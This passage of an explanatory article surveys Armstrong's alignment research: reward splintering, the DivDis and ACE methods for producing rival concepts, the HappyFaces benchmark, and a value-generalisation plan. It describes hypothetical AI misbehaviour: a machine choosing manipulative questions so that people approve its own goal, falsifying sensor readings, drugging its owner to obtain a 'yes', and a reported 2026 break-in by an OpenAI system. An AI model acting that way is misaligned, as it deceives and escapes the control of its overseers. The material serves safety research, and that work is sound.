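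Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist of the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could hold strong views without ever ranking these loyalties. When Yugoslavia broke up and communism collapsed, the loyalties conflicted, and even a perfect record of the person's earlier opinions might not have contained a ranking. Armstrong thought the same problem arose in deciding whether a being with no continuous experience or sense of identity could be happy, which he described as a choice people will have to make rather than a fact to discover. He still thought some answers were clearly better than others, and that a statue of a happy person should not count as happy.

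The choice matters because "happiness" is a goal as well as a description. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers people who cannot form new memories. A separate word for their happiness might be useful to a psychologist. But if a machine's goal were "true happiness" and its designers excluded these people from the concept, the machine could freely sacrifice their happiness for something else. Armstrong's instinct was to include them and exclude the program that prints "I am happy".

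People usually answer when asked about a preference, so it may be hard for a machine to tell whether an answer reports an existing preference or creates one. If different wordings produce different answers, the preference is probably unsettled, but then the machine can influence the answer by choosing the question. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a machine that can predict that one question will lead people to support one reward and another question will lead them to support a different one. By choosing the question, the machine comes close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it.

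Programmers could label some questions as manipulative and train the machine to avoid similar ones. But "manipulative" is itself a learned concept, and a sufficiently capable machine might find two questions that both count as acceptable but lead to opposite answers. Armstrong concluded that people would then have nothing left to teach it. He proposed that it should use its own judgement to extend its goals from what it had already learned, with extra caution. Yudkowsky had objected in 2008 that "ask" and "say yes" are also categories with boundaries. Armstrong's approach delays that difficulty, which could be valuable, but does not remove it.

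### Holtman's cats and dogs

AI safety researcher Koen Holtman questioned the link between splintering and distribution shift. He imagined a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. White cats and black dogs would then be out of distribution, but showing them to the classifier would not change its features F or probabilities Q. He suggested that splintering occurs when a learning system updates its own model, whereas distribution shift comes from outside the system. He added that in most machine learning systems the set of features never changes, and learning changes only Q.

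Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since ideas for handling one situation might apply to the other. Holtman replied that preventing them takes different measures. Engineers can prevent the first problem by controlling the machine's surroundings or detecting when they change, but to prevent the second they have to alter how the machine updates its model. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the machine off. Armstrong was more interested in what the machine could do for itself while still running. In 2022 he still held that a car painted a new colour and a complete change in physics lie on one continuum, which runs from cases with an easy answer to cases with no clear answer.

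Armstrong's formalism can describe Holtman's example, because E is part of a model. Adding white cats to E while keeping the same features counts as a refinement, after which "sort by colour" and "sort by species" give different results. But Holtman was right about the classifier, which has no record of the environments its training covered and does not detect the change. Either its engineers or another part of the system has to compare the new environment with those covered in training.

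Holtman also suggested preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, since these stay the same when the rest of the model changes. This keeps the reward well defined, but may not keep it tied to what people want. Armstrong had considered a machine that describes each object both by the object's real features and by the machine's detector readings. The two descriptions agree in training but differ if the machine interferes with a detector. A reward based on the readings would stay well defined even if the machine falsified them.

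### Detecting an ambiguity and resolving it

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky compares concepts from outside, already knowing the correct answer. Armstrong's formalism describes how a machine could itself detect that its training examples left something open. For example, a machine trained on Yudkowsky's photographs of ancient Greeks could detect the ambiguity in "alive" when it first encounters a patient who breathes but has no working mind. It would not need human values to do this, but it might need them to decide what to do next. D'Amour and colleagues found rival solutions by comparing separately trained networks, whereas Armstrong asked what a single machine should do once it finds them.

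The machine can detect only differences that its features can express. If it has no feature for minds, the unconscious patient simply looks alive. Features that never vary in training cause a related problem. A machine trained to distinguish happy people from sad ones sees only people, so being human makes no difference to its reward, and it might replace everyone with cheerful robots. Armstrong proposed adding a term that penalises unusual environments, for example

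R(e) + α log Q(e),

where Q is the distribution in training and α > 0. A world of robots or molecular smileys has almost no probability under Q, so the penalty would be very large. So would the penalty for a world that was merely later than the training period, if time was one of the features. Armstrong thought the penalty was almost certainly too strict and suggested letting chosen features vary freely. Someone then has to choose those features, and a wrong choice could reopen the gap.

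The term "natural" raises the same difficulty. A reader imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave them there, but Armstrong's definition excludes contrived rules such as an exception for two particular objects. A preference for natural refactorings, like any preference for simple concepts, can also favour the wrong one, as with the molecular smiley.

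The mathematics is also unfinished. In *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a specialist in category theory (the mathematics of structures and the transformations between them) found Armstrong's account of models sensible but the rules for moving between them unsettled. Armstrong had tried several definitions of an imperfect transition, but none covered the ordinary case in which new evidence changes a model's probabilities. Mathematicians can prove little about these transitions without an agreed definition. The specialist still expected that a suitable one exists, and that it could lead to guarantees that a method works or proofs that it cannot.

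Armstrong told Filan that the formalism might be too general. He could easily construct toy worlds in which extending a concept is simple, and others in which there are too many options and mistakes do too much harm. He thought that experiments would reveal more than theory about which kind of world people live in. He listed several ways to choose among rival extensions of a value, including relying on human feedback, taking the simplest option at each step, and starting from people's views about how their values should change. He did not know which would work best.

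## Concept extrapolation: producing rival concepts and asking which was meant

Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that learned this definition and now arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing several deaths. A stopped heart, a permanently unresponsive person and a decaying brain occurred together until surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept such as "death" to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

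Armstrong, one of the co-authors, has worked on this at his start-up, Aligned AI. A machine first learns several concepts that all fit its labelled examples but classify new, unlabelled cases differently. A person then indicates which concept was meant. Ordinary training produces only one concept, which leaves a person no alternatives to choose from.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a practical example of the problem from medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the tube, which makes it worse at finding untreated patients. A system that had learned both "collapsed lung" and "tube" could show a doctor an X-ray that fits only one of them.

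### How DivDis finds a second concept

Lee and colleagues explain their method, DivDis, with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could sort these perfectly by either animal or background. DivDis uses one shared network to convert each photograph into a set of features. It adds several "heads" to this network, which are small output layers that each use the shared features to give their own answer.

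Training penalises each head for its mistakes on the labelled photographs. With no other penalty, the heads would tend to learn the same easy concept, probably the background. DivDis therefore also shows them unlabelled photographs, including some of cows on sand and camels on grass, and penalises any two heads whose answers are statistically related. If p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs to which one head answers a and the other answers b, the penalty is their mutual information:

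I = Σ p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of the four combinations of animal and background:

| What the two heads do | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both go by background | 100% | 1 bit |
| One goes by background, the other gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| One goes by background, the other by animal | 50% | 0 bits |

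Simply rewarding disagreement would favour the pair that always give opposite answers, although both use only the background. Mutual information favours the pair that use different features. It has a loophole, however, because a head that calls every new photograph a cow also has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis closes the loophole with a third penalty for heads whose overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" differ from the proportions the designers expect. The total that training minimises is

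labelled errors + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × difference from expected proportions,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two extra penalties.

A person can then choose a head in three ways. They can label the new photographs on which the heads disagree most, or label a random selection, which usually takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the photographs. They can also choose without new labels, by using a visualisation that highlights the part of a training photograph each head relies on. If one head responds to the cow and the other to the grass, the person can see which to keep.

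Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a system handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two networks trained separately scored 36.0% with the same procedure for choosing between them, so the penalty for related answers accounted for most of the gap. With four labels from the new photographs, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128.

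DivDis was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the label. It scored 55.0% on the worst group. The best existing method scored 81.1% when researchers could adjust it using labels for every group, but 40.6% without them.

### What the method depends on

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues independently tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains its classifiers one after another and pushes each new one to contradict the earlier ones on the unlabelled cases. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the person always chose the best classifier available, so any failure came from the step that produces the rivals.

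Each method worked well only with a particular mixture of unlabelled cases. DivDis did best when the wanted and unwanted concepts agreed on half of them, and D-BAT when they agreed on none. Away from these mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. DivDis has trouble because it penalises mutual information between its heads. If animal and background disagree in only 10% of the unlabelled photographs, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.53 bits instead of zero. The penalty then pushes the heads to disagree about ordinary cows on grass as well.

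The choice of network mattered too. Switching from the best pretrained network to the second best could lower performance by 20 points, and no single network was best on both of the main image collections. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled examples fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. A simple network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4%, close to chance, while a more elaborate one's rose from 56.7% to 77.0%.

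Adding more heads did not help. With its second-best network, DivDis scored 49.4% on the bird photographs with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety alone guarantees little. For n new cases with two possible answers each, there can be 2n − 1 concepts (199 for 100 cases) that all disagree with each other on at least half the cases, and none of them does better than guessing. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias that favours sensible concepts, even when it produces several.

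### How many questions it takes

One correct yes/no answer is enough to decide between two rivals. Three answers are too few for 16 rivals, because they can form only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, so at least two rivals would share a pattern. Four answers can be enough if each question halves the remaining rivals, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. In general, a procedure guaranteed to separate N rivals needs at least log₂ N answers, rounded up.

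The earlier example with eight kinds of object left exactly 16 concepts, and a label for each of the four microscopic objects would show which one was meant. Asking about one rival at a time ("Did you mean this one?") could take 15 questions.

Because the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, a person has to answer only 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions to single out one concept from a million. But the machine has to find those questions, and the right concept has to be among the rivals it has produced, since answers can only eliminate rivals.

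### HappyFaces

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, published by Aligned AI in 2022, tests the first step, producing rival concepts. Its HappyFaces images show a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have HAPPY and unsmiling ones always have SAD. A system trained on them might learn to classify the expression or the text, and nothing in the images determines which its makers wanted. The task is to produce both classifiers.

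The system also gets unlabelled images, some of which show a smile with the word SAD or an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY. The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images that conflict in this way. A lower rate makes the task harder because the system has less evidence that expression and text can vary separately.

The test images contain equal numbers of the four combinations, and the score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. A score of 0.75 means little, because a system can get it by mostly random behaviour. For instance, if both classifiers classify by the text, the text classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right half the time, which averages to 0.75.

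Aligned AI reported that its then-unpublished method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. Its average score over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903, measured as the area under the performance curve and scaled so that a perfect system gets 1. From a realistic starting point of 0.75, these scores cover about 70% and 61% of the distance to a perfect score. They are the company's own figures, for a test it designed. The company compared its method with DivDis, which it noted works best at a mix rate of about 50%.

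One commenter thought the benchmark amounted to clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups. An algorithm could sort the images into four groups and use the labelled images to recognise the two it had seen before. It could then produce two classifiers by labelling the other two groups one way in the first and the opposite way in the second. The commenter didn't expect this simple method to win, but thought a specialised clustering algorithm might.

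The objection is fair for HappyFaces, where the designers know that exactly two features matter. It is harder to apply when nobody knows how many features matter. With three features that always agreed in training, there would be eight groups, six of them new, and 2^6 = 64 ways to label the new ones. Only three of those labelings would follow a single feature. Clustering would find the groups but would not identify those three labelings.

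Another reader asked what would stop competitors from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. The organisers said they would ask competitors not to, because cropping would rely on the competitors' own knowledge of the features. Koen Holtman replied that this restriction made sense for a benchmark but not for a product, because he would want a safety system he bought to contain as much knowledge of the problem as possible. Aligned AI agreed that engineers should use their knowledge and said its method was meant to help them when features unexpectedly stopped occurring together in a system already in use.

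### Returning for the coin

Aligned AI then applied its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. As *CoinRun* describes, an agent trained with the coin always on the right explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It received no rewards and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

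A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two rewards. For the other ACE agent, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of each reward, and picked the one that showed success. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps using the chosen reward. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule of moving right and jumping | 55.50% | 0 |
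| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The company describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. This is true if each agent is measured by its gain over the simple rule, but the number of levels in which the agent got the coin rose by about a fifth. The ACE agent's behaviour is better evidence than these figures that its goal had changed. In a level where the standard agent had passed the coin and kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

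The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. The company didn't compare it with an agent trained on true rewards for randomly placed coins, so it's unclear how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from poor play. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce the result from the paper alone. In 2022 Armstrong told Filan that the company was getting around to publishing its image method. In 2026 he wrote that, to his knowledge, no other approach had matched the company's results on such challenges, but he gave no new figures. Benoit and colleagues independently tested DivDis and D-BAT, which, like ACE, use unlabelled data to produce rival concepts, but they did not test ACE itself.

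### Cases nobody has supplied and concepts nobody has proposed

All these methods need unlabelled examples of the new cases. The CoinRun agent could separate the two goals only after it had visited levels with the coin elsewhere. This seems to rule these methods out for molecular smileys, since none exist. Aligned AI hopes that a future system will detect an ambiguity from a single image, or even from one that it only predicts. A machine that considers making molecular smileys has to represent them, and it could ask about them before building any. That would answer part of Yudkowsky's argument about cases that programmers do not foresee, since the machine would identify them instead. No published work on ACE or DivDis has tested this.

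The unlabelled cases also limit the number of rivals. Armstrong gave Filan the example of labelled images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to distinguish the two classes, so the data contain hundreds of features. If the unlabelled images pair a zero with a one, the useful rivals are "upper digit" and "lower digit", but different rivals become useful if the images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

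Filan doubted that this would be enough in a world where something is always new. The record of Bitcoin transactions, for example, grows almost every day. A rival concept could be that a person wants a high bank balance now but a low one once the record reaches a new length. Armstrong answered that such rivals are like "grue" and that a machine should ignore a reversal that happens for no apparent reason. Nothing in people's other preferences, or in their opinions about how their preferences should change, suggests such a reversal. When Filan pressed him on how to program this, he proposed scoring rivals on several criteria, including simplicity. So the method has to favor some concepts over others before anyone asks a question.

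A machine could also try to satisfy several rivals at once, as the prudent agent did. That agent could average its two rewards because it could get the coin and then continue to the right. Averaging works badly when the goals compete for resources. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces either 1 point of happiness for people or 10 points' worth of videos of happy people. To maximise the average, it would spend everything on videos. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the rewards instead. If x units go to people, the total is

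log(x) + log(10(100 − x)),

which is highest at x = 50. The machine then spends half its resources on people, however cheap the videos are.

But with 16 such rivals, only a sixteenth would go to the right one. And if one rival rewards exactly what another penalizes, there may be no good compromise. Armstrong accepted this and called the combination a placeholder.

He thought people paid too much attention to choosing among rivals, and that one of the bigger challenges was having the right concept among them. He told Filan that if a machine is undecided between actual happy people and videos of them, most of the problem is already solved. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies a related question mathematically. It treats each stated requirement as a "proxy" for what people want, and examines how many proxies a learner must see before it performs well on a wider family of them. The guarantees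 depend on assumptions about how the proxies it has seen relate to the rest, so a learner cannot get from a few requirements to all the others without such an assumption.

On 12 July 2022, Nate Soares, who had posed the challenge about "the faciest possible thing", published "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", which links to the HappyFaces benchmark. Speaking to Filan, Armstrong described Soares's wider worry as a "left turn", after which an AI's abilities extend to new situations much more easily than its goals do. Armstrong thought concept extrapolation addressed this directly, because the machine would revise its goals whenever it revised its model of the world.

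A successful method would achieve that, but HappyFaces does not show that any method does. A HappyFaces classifier retrains once on a fixed set of images and never gains the sort of new ability that Soares worried about. Filan similarly suggested that a powerful AI might need changes that no image classifier would reveal. Armstrong agreed that success with images would not be a reason to trust the method with such an AI. He was using images to develop a theory, which he would want to be solid before anyone relied on it.

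### Whether the answer can settle the boundary

Asking is easy in DivDis and HappyFaces because a program displays a picture, a person labels it, and the classifier cannot influence the person. Yudkowsky, however, was concerned with machines that act, and he had warned that "ask", "me" and "say yes" are also concepts with boundaries, as is "agreement" in Hibbard's revised design.

Asking could fail because the machine might misunderstand who "me" refers to. One reader of *Unnatural Categories* suggested telling the machine to model his brain and work out what was right from that. Another replied by imagining an owner who identifies himself to the machine by his DNA, some brain scans and a record of his life. The machine later meets a superintelligence that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps and has simulated vast numbers of beings who fit the owner's description but desperately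 want the pebbles sorted. The machine concludes that its owner wants this too, and helps sort them.

Much depends on what the machine uses the answer for. Suppose it is unsure whether its owner meant "smile" to cover expressions (E) or text (T). It shows the owner a smiling face with the word SAD and asks whether this is a smile. If the owner would say yes 95% of the time under E and 5% of the time under T, a yes multiplies the odds in favour of E by

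P(yes | E) / P(yes | T) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Suppose the machine drugs the owner so that he says yes to everything. Both probabilities become 1, so their ratio is 1 and the answer carries no information. A machine whose goal is to hear "yes" would have a reason to use the drug, but one that is uncertain about its goal and treats the answer as evidence about it would gain nothing. It would also learn nothing from building molecular-scale speakers that say "yes".

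Uncertainty therefore removes the simplest version of Yudkowsky's problem, but the numbers 0.95 and 0.05 depend on the machine's beliefs about who its owner is, what counts as an answer and when the owner is answering freely. If it mistakes the simulated pebble-sorters for its owner, it will treat their wishes as excellent evidence. Armstrong told Filan that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards people's real values, and that a machine could easily judge this if it already knew those values, but the machine does not know them at the start.

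The machine can also become certain of the wrong concept. Suppose its owner meant happiness, but the machine considers only expressions and text as candidates. The owner's answers about ordinary pictures will usually fit expressions better. Three independent answers that each favour expressions by 19 to 1 give combined odds of 6,859 to 1. The machine then has little reason to ask again, although both candidates were wrong.

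A commenter on one of Armstrong's explanations raised a difficulty with programming an AI to ask which concept was meant. An engineer working on an image classifier can show someone pictures, but an advanced AI might need to ask about two abstract concepts that no person can easily interpret. The commenter suggested making the AI want to find out what people mean, so that it would use its own intelligence to ask well. But asking would then no longer protect against mistakes in that motivation, because an AI that misunderstood "find out what people mean" would base its questions on the misunderstanding.

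The regress remains, but it may do less harm than Yudkowsky implies. A machine with a rough idea of "ask" and "me" can get useful answers while it deals with ordinary people in ordinary conversations, and people can check that it is using those words properly. The danger grows when the machine can create copies of people, alter their minds or choose questions that lead them to a particular answer. Armstrong called asking a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people, and said it would ultimately not work. He expected later systems to need an idealised version of human feedback, which would itself be an extrapolated concept.

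### Armstrong's plan for value generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on "value generalisation", an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have seen. He distinguished three approaches:

| Approach | What happens in a new situation |
|---|---|
| Naive generalisation | The system applies its existing concepts unchanged, as an ordinary classifier does |
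| Guided generalisation | People notice the errors and keep correcting the system |
| Explicit generalisation | The system has its own ability to extend concepts well, and human oversight helps but is not essential |

Armstrong thinks present AI systems rely on the first two. He wants to build the third in stages. The system would first learn to recognise situations that are new in a way that could matter to its values, and to stop when it meets one. It would then learn to identify the relevant values and concepts, so that it could ask a useful question. Eventually it would extend the values correctly with less and less help.

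He argued for treating values separately from other knowledge. A machine can test its beliefs about the world by making predictions, and it can drop the concept "human" if another description predicts better. Its values can't be tested this way, and people would not want it to drop "human" from its goals because the concept no longer helped it predict.

To illustrate what he thinks is missing, Armstrong gave a puzzle to Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The puzzle adapts the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by producing a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. Claude answered that the fellow was human. It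 recognised the story about Plato and recommended using a plucked bird, but did not consider that the fellow might be one.

This was a single informal test of one model, and Armstrong did not report giving the puzzle to people. He admitted the wording was misleading and said this was the point, because an AI needs to notice when a description leaves out what matters. But many people would probably also take "one of his fellows" to mean a person. One commenter objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this particular puzzle, but he expected it to fail on others because describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem.

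Armstrong has a commercial interest in the argument. He was looking for funding and leaning towards a company that would sell the resulting systems, because he thought other researchers ignore safety methods published only in academic papers, or use them just to make AI more capable. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) says he needs investment or grants, a small research team and a small to medium amount of computing power. He acknowledged that the work is risky, because a method for generalising values would probably improve an AI's other abilities too, but argued that it is safer to develop the method early, while the systems are weaker.

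Commenters disagreed about whether current systems lack the ability Armstrong described. One thought language models generalise less well than people, but that critics exaggerate the difference. Another argued that models learn human values from human writing and mostly follow them until later training spoils this. A third agreed that models understand human concepts fairly well after their initial training, but said that training them to succeed at tasks then teaches them bad goals, citing the OpenAI system that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The same commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions satisfied its moral goals. Armstrong replied that a good theory of generalisation would let researchers test this and partly prove it. He had not published such a theory, and when another reader asked what the research would look like in practice, he declined to share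 all the details.
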